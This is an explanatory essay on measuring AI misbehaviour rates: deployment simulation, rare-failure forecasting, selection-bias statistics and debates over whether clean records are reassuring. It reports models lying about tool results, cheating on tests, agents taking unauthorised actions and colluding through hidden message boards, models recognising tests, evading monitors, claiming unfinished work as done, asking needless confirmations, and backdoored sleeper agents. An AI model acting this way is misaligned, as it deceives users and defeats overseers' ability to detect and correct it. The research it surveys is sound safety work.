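The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or found | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
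| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast clearly succeeded in predicting that lying about tools would roughly triple. The last, for calculator hacking, was the least accurate. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low, so a developer relying on it would have expected the problem almost to disappear, but it tripled.

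In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues attribute the missed prediction mainly to differences between the simulation and the live product, many of which engineers can probably fix. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The median error across all the releases studied was 1.5-fold.

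OpenAI's existing method for launch decisions uses "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that earlier models handled badly. Across three launches, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). But three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the method predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation still does better, with nine correct out of ten compared with seven for Challenging Prompts, though ten cases is a very small sample.

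A simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Overall, the simulation did not beat this "no change" forecast for GPT-5.4. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but a result at least that favourable on the study's main measure would occur about two-thirds of the time if neither method were better. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 cases where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the nine where they were stable. Before release, a developer doesn't know which rates will change. OpenAI's summary for general readers compares the simulation with "no change" only where rates changed a lot, which makes the method look better than it does in the paper.

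The paper describes its weak points well. The researchers registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, before looking at the results. They later found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and correcting each one made deployment simulation look worse by comparison. Public registration also makes a missing result suspicious, as does a promise to publish every system card.

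### What a good forecast can miss

An accurate forecast doesn't prove that the graders find every failure. If they miss half of a model's lies about tools both in the simulation and after release, the forecast and the result will agree, but both will be half the true rate. The graders for misalignment also read the model's written reasoning, so a model that learned to keep its intentions out of that reasoning would look better both before and after release.

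A measured rate can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than it did between that model and the next. Users ask different things at different times, and OpenAI also changes the system prompt, so *r* in the formula from the first section depends on the users and the system prompt as well as the model.

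OpenAI estimates that the simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times in a billion messages. An entirely new kind of misbehaviour must be more common than that to be detected. The researchers found none after GPT-5.4's release, but their check could rule out only kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming the audit never overlooks a kind that appears ten or more times in the sample.

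Agents are harder to simulate than chat, because an unreleased model can't safely repeat its predecessor's work on live systems. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. When an AI judge compared a real session with a simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

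The original session is a less useful guide when the new model takes a different path, so the simulation is probably least realistic when an agent does something its predecessor never tried, such as attacking another company's server.

### Telling tests from real conversations

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and replaying real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for "metagaming", or thinking about how someone might be checking or scoring its work.

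| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Six groups of conventional tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0.84% to 76% |

Conventional tests were easy to recognise from features such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests, people were trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

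These figures overstate how often a model notices a test while it is working, because the copies had the whole transcript and a direct question, whereas the working model was occupied with a task. In 27% of runs in tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 said in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment. It said this in 1.2% of runs in tests for reward hacking and in 0.018% of real conversations. It may sometimes have suspected a test without writing that down. Even on these lower figures, results from the scheming tests are much more open to distortion than results from replayed chats.

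### A version outsiders can run

Outsiders can also replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations published. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with newer models and compared the results with rates in real use. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. If the true rate were ten per 100,000, an estimate off by a factor of 2.44 would be about four or 24.

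Estimates based on WildChat are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but often too rough to compare two similar models. When researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in the WildChat replay about as often as in real use. The models in the original conversations did not do this, so a replay can reveal a failure that is new to the model under test.

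Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, but this seems to matter less than one might expect. In the main study, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Forecasts of how often a model conceals its uncertainty worsened most.

WildChat is a much poorer guide to how agents behave. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agent work, such as lying about tools, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. They put the average error for all misalignment at 3.6-fold, so a few very large errors probably account for much of the 37-fold difference.

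Outsiders can use public conversations to compare different companies' models on the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, and they ranked in almost the same order on both tests.

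This may mean that ordinary chats reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or that common faults, such as making things up, determine both rankings. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Failures too rare to sample

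A model can pass every test and still fail in use because users send it far more prompts than testers do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a few hundred test prompts. For each prompt, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that a reply will show the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model has refused every time may still have a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer.

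The method relies on a regular pattern in the worst prompts. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by about the same factor. In this invented example, it halves at each step:

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
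| 10,000 | 10⁻², or 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹, or 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would probably see no failure, but could expect one of the next 100,000 prompts to produce a failure about one in every ten times it is run.

To make a real forecast, the researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

Among the worst prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ is roughly a straight line:

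log S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of *n* prompts should score about as high as the level that one prompt in *n* exceeds, so they set S(ψ) to 1/*n* and solve for ψ:

ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous substances were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low.

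Those results cover deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test, while a popular model may receive millions of times as many prompts. AI models also wrote both the testing and the checking prompts, which came from the same source. Real users may ask things that no test prompt resembles.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that a forecast based on a test's ten highest scores can be far too low if a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test, because those scores then come only from ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models.

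One example, chosen for its large error, used 250 prompts to forecast the worst result from another 2,050. The forecast was about 60 times too low, even though the second set was only eight times as large. The proposed remedy is to train models so that their worst failures fall on the line used for forecasting. This worked on models with up to 8 billion parameters, but as with other safety training, a model could learn to score well without becoming safer.

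Another difficulty is that most tests take only one or a few replies to each prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When they took the single most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

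One reply per prompt is enough for deployment simulation because it averages over a very large random sample. But a single reply gives little information about how a model responds to any particular prompt, such as one that an attacker could send thousands of times.

Angell and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make rare harmful replies more common, then gave each harmful reply less weight to make up for this. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain reply, that reply counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. This gave accurate estimates of how often the original model fails, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

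*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's replies. The method turns random numbers into prompts, then repeatedly searches near the prompts that produced the worst replies, keeping track of how rare each step was. With as few as 200 prompts, it could estimate the probability of extremely long answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chatbot users don't choose prompts this way, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

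### Conversations that turn sour

OpenAI also searches real conversations for unreported failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether ChatGPT caused this. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models.

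One user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked ChatGPT where it was centred. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake and kept insisting that there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it could not do. Few people would share a screenshot of either conversation, so this search finds some of the dull failures that viral posts leave out.

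Checking only conversations in which the user's mood worsens probably misses most breaches. If moods worsen in 10% of conversations, and those conversations are twice as likely as the rest to contain a breach, they would make up only about 18% of all conversations with a breach. This method is especially likely to miss flattery because many people enjoy it, as the A/B test of GPT-4o suggested.

The judges make mistakes as well. When Sheahan compared them with human experts, GPT-5 found more of the real problems and raised fewer false alarms than OpenAI's older models. Bad behaviour was far more common in the test than in normal traffic, where false alarms would make up a larger share of what the judges flag. The article compares models and gives examples of the failures the search found, but it publishes no overall rate of misbehaviour, so the public can't learn from it how common those failures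 are.

### Tests that count every run

Some tests of agents do report how many runs were made, although they cover artificial tasks and not everyday work. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took 19 unauthorised actions across ten of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one of those ten runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine involved Claude Mythos 5. That is about 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs and 21% of Mythos 5's 43. Five other models took no such action in 44 runs.

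The runs had other unusual conditions besides open internet access and disabled safeguards. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution, though agents misbehaved in some runs without this fault. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

AISI examined this test because its security team had noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Choosing a test because something went wrong in it makes the behaviour look more common than it is across all similar tests. AISI has since begun auditing past tests for behaviour it may have overlooked. Publishing the number of tests in which it finds none would help correct that impression.

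AISI also measured how often five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, for example by looking up solutions online. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and the other models' rates ranged from 7.8% to 12.6%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An AI monitor counted the cases and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. Asking the models would not have reliably revealed the missed cases, because they described their actions as wrong in fewer than half of the cases.

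In December 2026, the safety startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of cheating in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1%. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

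Low rates of cheating can still matter. Gray Swan points out that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If an agent cheats on 0.8% of independent opportunities, it has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100. But nobody has measured how often ordinary work offers opportunities like those in Gray Swan's scenarios. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests, so its 0.8% rate may underestimate how often it cheats in real work.

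On CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 has an 11% chance of cheating, almost three times its rate in Gray Swan's tracker. It was still the most honest model on CheatBench, and the runner-up, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. But in Gray Swan's tracker, four OpenAI models cheated less than Opus 5.5. A model's rate, and even its rank, can therefore depend heavily on which scenarios the testers choose.

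iAfrica notes that most public data on model safety come from developers' own tests. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It developed 12 new safety tests with the chipmaker Nvidia, which also makes AI models, but the tracker still ranks Nvidia's models among the worst for cheating. A developer testing its own models could have kept a result like that private.

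## Correcting a risk estimate for missing evidence

Most people who want to estimate the risk from an AI model have a system card, some news stories and a few test results, rather than a random sample of its conversations. They know that other cases are missing, and statisticians have developed several ways to correct for this. The simplest needs only a rough judgement of how cases are filtered out, while the most elaborate need data that no AI developer has published.

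### Putting the filter into the likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous disposition, such as a tendency to sabotage safety research. The public record on the model then turns out to be clean. They judge that a clean record had a 20% chance if the model has the disposition and a 99% chance if it doesn't, which allows for an occasional false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is dangerous is now:

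(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 2.2%

This calculation ignores filtering. On these figures, a dangerous model has an 80% chance of doing something that would alarm the public if it came out. Suppose there is a 7 in 8 chance that this behaviour stays private because of the release gate, training that only hides bad behaviour, or the developer's choices about publishing. A dangerous model's chance of a clean record is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.9, and the estimate falls only from 10% to 9.2%. Filtering would also hide some false alarms about safe models, but allowing for that changes the result by less than 0.1 percentage points.

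Someone who thinks this filter is as likely to exist as not should average 0.2 and 0.9 before applying the rule. The average is 0.55, and the rule then gives an estimate of 5.8%.

The same correction also reduces how much alarming evidence should raise the estimate. Suppose a research team publishes a transcript in which a model sabotages its overseer. If the team chose that one scenario in advance, a dangerous model might have had a 30% chance of producing the result and a safe one 1%, so the estimated probability that the model is dangerous rises from 10% to 77%. If the team tried 100 scenarios and published the worst, those chances might be 95% and 60%, and the same transcript would raise the estimate only to 15%.

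All these probabilities are judgements, so it helps to run the calculation backwards. A person who lowers a risk estimate from 10% to below 1% because of a clean record must believe that a dangerous model had less than a 9% chance of producing one. Many people who would accept the lower estimate might hesitate to accept that premise.

### Dividing reports by the chance of a report

Someone who can put a number on the passage probability can estimate a rate by rearranging the formula from the first section:

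r = public reports / (N × s)

For the ten reports and billion conversations in that section's example, if s is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the rate is between one in a million and one in 100,000. The economist Charles Manski has argued since around 1990 that researchers should publish the whole range in such cases. They can narrow it by assuming more, but each added assumption makes the result less credible. The 2% to 12% given for the developer that published 90 of its 100 tests was a range of this kind.

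Even if outsiders know nothing else about s, they know it can't exceed 1, so ten genuine reports mean the rate is at least one in 100 million. Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases this way, as a lower bound on the true amount of harm. But this bound can be too high if some reports are false or don't fit the definition, as when a database search counted the OpenAI statement as thousands of harms.

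Mengesha and colleagues' rule is to abstain if experts can't agree on an estimate or if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and to treat the abstention as a finding. An outsider who thinks s lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 should also abstain.

Changes over time are easier to estimate, because an unknown s cancels out if it stays constant:

new rate / old rate = (new reports / old reports) × (old N / new N) × (old s / new s)

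If reports of failures double while use triples, the number of reports per use has fallen by a third. But if people have also become half as likely to report each failure, the failure rate has risen by a third.

Drug safety researchers have measured s. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to a regulator, but mostly they don't. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these reports with more thorough counts. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, so s was about 6%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. A hundred reports would mean about 1,700 reactions at the median, and between 560 and 5,000 across that middle range. In some studies of general practice, doctors reported serious reactions more often than other reactions, but in several hospital studies about 95%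 of serious reactions went unreported.

The 6% figure is not a reliable estimate of s for AI. A doctor has a form to fill in, a regulator to send it to and usually a good idea of which drug the patient took, so the figure for a chatbot's dull errors is probably much lower. For a chatbot that threatens a user, it could be higher. AI researchers could measure s as Hazell and Shakir's studies did, by counting failures thoroughly in one place and checking how many had already been reported. If a bank audited its coding agents' sessions and found 50 failures, of which its staff had reported two, s would be about 4% for that kind of work.

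### When nobody has found anything

A test with no failures still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If the rate is *r*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of roughly:

*r* = 3 / *n*

This is called the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

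OpenAI's deployment simulation used about 1.3 million conversations. If a behaviour appeared in none of them, its rate could still be as high as 2.3 per million. If a model had, say, a billion conversations a day, that rate would mean about 2,300 cases a day. These figures are upper limits rather than estimates, so the true number could be zero.

The limit is higher if the grader misses failures. If it catches a share *d* of them, the formula becomes 3 / (*n* × *d*), so a grader that catches half doubles the limit to 4.6 per million. Testers can estimate *d* by training a model to misbehave in a known way and mixing its transcripts into the sample. If the grader flags 45 of 60 planted failures, *d* is 75%. But planted failures tend to be cruder than natural ones, so this figure will often be too high.

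Graders also flag good replies by mistake. The usual correction handles both kinds of error:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (*d* − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a grader flags 50 of 100,000 replies. It catches half of the bad replies and wrongly flags 30 in every 100,000 good ones. The true rate of bad replies is then about 40 per 100,000. Correcting only for the missed bad replies would give 100, and correcting only for the false alarms would give 20.

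Repeated runs of the same scenario can make a sample look larger than it is. If a team runs 50 scenarios 20 times each and sees no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, provided the 1,000 runs are independent. If the model instead behaves the same way in every run of a scenario, the team has only 50 independent trials, and the limit is about 6%.

Some failures would be disastrous even once, so a low rate isn't reassuring. Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one failure as 1 minus the product of each prompt's chance of passing safely. If every conversation has a 1 in 100 million chance of going wrong, a test of 1.3 million conversations has about a 99% chance of finding no failures, but a billion conversations are almost certain to include at least one.

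Tests of what a model is able to do have a similar blind spot. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put all dangers on a single scale and assume that tests never raise false alarms. The estimate is the highest level of danger that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high. If the tests cover the scale evenly, with sensitivity *k*, then:

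P(tests miss everything above level *y*) = exp(−*k* × (true level − *y*))

Suppose a model is at level 8 and the developer has promised to act if it passes level 7. The tests have a 14% chance of missing this if their sensitivity is 2, and an 82% chance if it is 0.2. If no test covers anything above level 5, the estimate stays at 5 or below however dangerous the model becomes. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend building some tests near the level that models seem to have reached and others for much more severe dangers.

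### Counting what two searches both missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and fishing again. If a fifth of the second catch carries a mark, the first catch probably included about a fifth of the fish. The same reasoning works for any two independent lists:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both

A possible example is the two lists of sites that OpenAI's agents had used as message boards. CivAI's list has 18 sites, and the list from Von Arx's group has 23. *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman) gives no figure for the overlap. If the lists shared 15 sites, the estimated total would be 18 × 23 / 15, or about 28. The lists would include 26 different sites between them, so about two would be missing from both. If they shared five, the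 estimate would be about 83, with about 47 missing.

The estimate will be too low if one group copies sites from another's list. Suppose there are 100 sites, and two groups searching independently find 18 and 23 of them. Their lists would share about four sites, which gives roughly the right total. If one group also copied 11 sites from the other's list, without changing the length of either list, the lists would share 15 sites and the estimate would drop to 28.

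The real lists were probably far from independent. Von Arx told Satter and Seetharaman that her group had tallied "credible finds", which suggests its list included other people's discoveries. Axios reports that the original researchers added ten sites to their report after volunteers started a shared chat server for the search. Many investigators also searched for the same text and usernames, so a site where agents wrote something different could be missing from every list. Comparing three or more lists can reveal some of this dependence, but it can't account for sites that no search could have found.

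The formula will instead overestimate the total if one group searches only wikis and another only link shorteners, because they will find few of the same sites. If they find none in common, the formula gives no finite answer.

Developers could use this method more reliably than outsiders, because they can set up independent searches of the same transcripts. Suppose an automated monitor finds 40 failures, and people who haven't seen its results find 30, including 20 of the same ones. The estimated total is 60. The monitor caught 20 of the 30 failures that people found, so the value of *d* to use in the rule of three is about two-thirds. Both estimates will still be too optimistic if some failures are hard for both people and monitors to spot.

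### Modelling the selection itself

Economists face a version of this problem when they study wages, because they can see what people earn only if those people have jobs. James Heckman, in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979), proposed estimating two equations together. One predicts who gets into the sample, and the other predicts the outcome. If unmeasured factors affect both, the average in the sample is off by a predictable amount:

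average observed = true average + ρ × σ × λ

Here ρ is the correlation between the unmeasured factors in the two equations, σ is the spread of the unmeasured factors in the outcome, and λ grows as a smaller share of cases enters the sample. When one case in ten enters, λ is about 1.75.

For AI incidents, the outcome could be severity. Suppose one incident in ten becomes public. If severe incidents are more likely to become public, with a ρ of 0.5, published incidents will on average be 0.88 standard deviations more severe than all incidents. If developers mostly hide the severe ones, so that ρ is −0.5, published incidents will be milder than average by the same amount. Outsiders don't even know the sign of ρ, which may differ between incidents that a developer reports and those that users post.

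To estimate ρ, Heckman's method needs information about the cases missing from the sample. A labour survey includes people without jobs, but outsiders have no list of unpublished AI incidents. The method also works much better with a variable that affects whether a case enters the sample but not its outcome. Studies of women's wages have often used the number of young children. For AI incidents, the variable might be how busy the news was that week, since an election can reduce coverage of an incident without making it less severe. OpenAI's disclosure procedure should give the company a list of cases that employees flagged but reviewers rejected. A researcher with access to that list could at least try the method.

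Medical researchers have a related problem, because journals prefer striking results. If they know how much more likely a striking result is to be published, they can reduce its weight by that factor. Suppose scenarios in which a model misbehaves are ten times as likely to be published as scenarios in which it doesn't, and 30 of 40 published scenarios show misbehaviour. Counting each of the 30 as a tenth of a scenario gives 3 with misbehaviour and 10 without, so the model misbehaved in about 23% of all the scenarios researchers tried, compared with 75% of the published ones.

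In medicine, researchers can estimate the factor of ten from the studies themselves. When many trials test the same drug, the results of small trials should scatter evenly around those of the large ones. If small trials with disappointing results are missing, journals or authors probably held them back. Replications also help, since they show what researchers find when the result will be published either way. Research on misalignment seldom offers either kind of evidence. Each team invents its own scenarios, runs them on different models and measures different behaviour, and developers may retire a model before anyone repeats the work. Registering every scenario in advance would be more useful than improving the correction formula.

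### Behaviour that waits

All of these methods fail if the behaviour occurs only in conditions that the sample doesn't include. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is of a kind that testers can't sample, such as a session in which an agent controls a company's backups. The model could misbehave in all of those sessions, so the upper limit on its overall rate is:

(share not sampled × 1) + (share sampled × 3 / *n*)

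With 1.3 million clean conversations, the limit is about 1,002 per million rather than 2.3. Sampling a hundred times as many conversations would barely lower that limit. Data from a trial release can partly fix this, as Jones and colleagues note, but not if people later use the model differently.

A model can also behave well because somebody may be watching. If it misbehaves only when it is sure that nobody will notice, s and the number of reports are both close to zero, and dividing the reports by s gives no useful answer. Two searches of its transcripts would both miss the behaviour. In the calculation with Bayes' rule, a clean record becomes as probable for a dangerous model as for a safe one, so an estimate of 10% stays at 10% after any number of clean conversations.

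In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and in some cases training against it taught the model to recognise the cue more precisely. Because the researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, the experiment is evidence that it can survive training, but not that developers' models have it.

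### Is good behaviour reassuring?

Researchers who agree on how released models behave can still disagree about whether future models will cause a catastrophe. Much of the disagreement comes from different views of how likely a dangerous model would be to behave in ways that reveal the danger.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who previously worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, argues that good behaviour is strong evidence. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he points out that models have become more capable without becoming ruthless, and that they mostly follow their developers' intentions. He also reinterprets some of the alarming cases, such as an experiment in which a model acting as a share trader bought stock on an illegal tip. The rate was close to 0% when instructions strongly discouraged this and close to 100% when they encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso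 concludes that the model was trying to guess what its managers wanted.

He considers the objection that models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to hide a plot in their written reasoning, unless training teaches them to, and that nobody has seen them plotting to take over the world. In other words, he thinks s is high for this kind of behaviour, so the absence of reports is some evidence that it isn't happening.

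That premise has become harder to defend. Tests of Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity found that the model often suspected it was being evaluated without writing this down, and GPT-6 Astra was better than earlier models at evading monitors when told to. Anthropic has also admitted that chains of thought leaked into its reward calculations, which is close to the exception Garriga-Alonso made for training. These findings make the lack of visible plotting less informative, though they aren't evidence that any model is plotting.

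Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, takes a more cautious view in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He thinks that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Perhaps the most important good news, in his view, is that models show little sign of scheming or colluding, which lets developers use them to monitor one another. He adds that if models did scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard. Replying to critics, Barak accepted that actual alignment may be worse than observed alignment, but said that the gap has a limit. One critic objected that developers keep training against whatever misalignment they can see, so their models will come to look aligned whether or not they are.

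The evidence since Barak wrote in March 2026 is mixed. Starting in May, OpenAI's agents used the German wiki to share answers, which is collusion of a sort, although they were trying to do well on exercises. Claude models also mislabelled transcripts when they disapproved of how the labels would be used, which is a problem for anyone relying on models as monitors. But the agents made little effort to disguise the wiki posts, and people eventually found them, so s may have been low for only a few months, which is less worrying than if it stayed low.

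Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no more progress on alignment. If that change came entirely from watching how models behave, the behaviour would have to be between 8 and 19 times as probable if AI doesn't cause human extinction as if it does. A clean record could not justify so large a change if a dangerous model would also have kept one 90% of the time. Dalrymple also had other reasons, including optimism about using weaker, trusted models to oversee stronger ones.

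### The case that the hard part is still ahead

Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, agrees that current models are "pretty well aligned". But he argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that this is weak evidence about later models. Developers can still find and fix faults because people can read a transcript and judge whether the model did something wrong. They will lose that method when models do work that people can't check.

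Hubinger also thinks the misalignment found so far was the easy kind. Models wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning, and researchers could bring out the behaviour with invented scenarios. Subtler misalignment would be less likely to appear among the known cases, which is itself a selection effect. He expects more capable models to be better at hiding misalignment, so s would fall as the danger grew. He hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internal activity will hold up better than tests of behaviour, because a smarter model can act well in a test but may not be able to do so without thinking about it.

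His own estimates show that an absence of observed failures can lower the estimated risk of one danger while leaving another almost unchanged. In early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that training on text alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model. Developers have since trained much larger models without this happening, and he has lowered the figure to 1–5%. If the midpoints represent his views, he treated that experience as about 2.6 times as likely if the danger wasn't real as if it was. He had given a 20–25% chance of catastrophe from training models to pursue long-term goals in the real world, such as running a company. He remains most worried about this kind of training, because developers had done little of it when he wrote.

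Others quoted by Transformer take a similar view. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects many methods to break down once models are superhuman. These remarks date from early 2026, and an argument that the hard part hasn't started needs to be checked regularly against what models can now do. If models pass the point at which the argument's proponents expected trouble and still behave well under close inspection, that should count as evidence against it.

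Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* challenges the assumption that released models behave well. The post draws mainly on one researcher's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large tasks that are hard to check, the models often stopped early and claimed to have finished, or cheated without clearly saying so. Unfinished work was easy to miss, but Opus 4.5 usually admitted to it when asked directly.

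Copies of the model asked to review the work often overlooked cheating unless they were told to look for it, and runs that cheated could look better than honest runs that had achieved more. A user who tries a task several times and keeps the best-reviewed result may therefore be selecting for cheating.

Anthropic's system cards had led the post's author to expect better, and the author partly blames the company for fitting its models too closely to its own tests. In the formula, this means s is low for sloppy work on difficult tasks. But the author warns that misbehaviour is more common and easier to see on such tasks than in typical use, so this experience can't be used to estimate an average rate. The author interprets the behaviour as the result of models learning to appear successful, not as a secret plan, and gives a 70% chance that this exact problem will be much smaller within a year.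 The longer-term worry is that rewarding apparent success in training could also produce schemers, which would have a strong reason to look good in use.

### Are alarming cases over-counted?

The third position is that the alarming cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Summerfield and colleagues cite a famous story in which GPT-4 supposedly tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. With that much help, a model with no tendency to scheme might well have produced the same lie.

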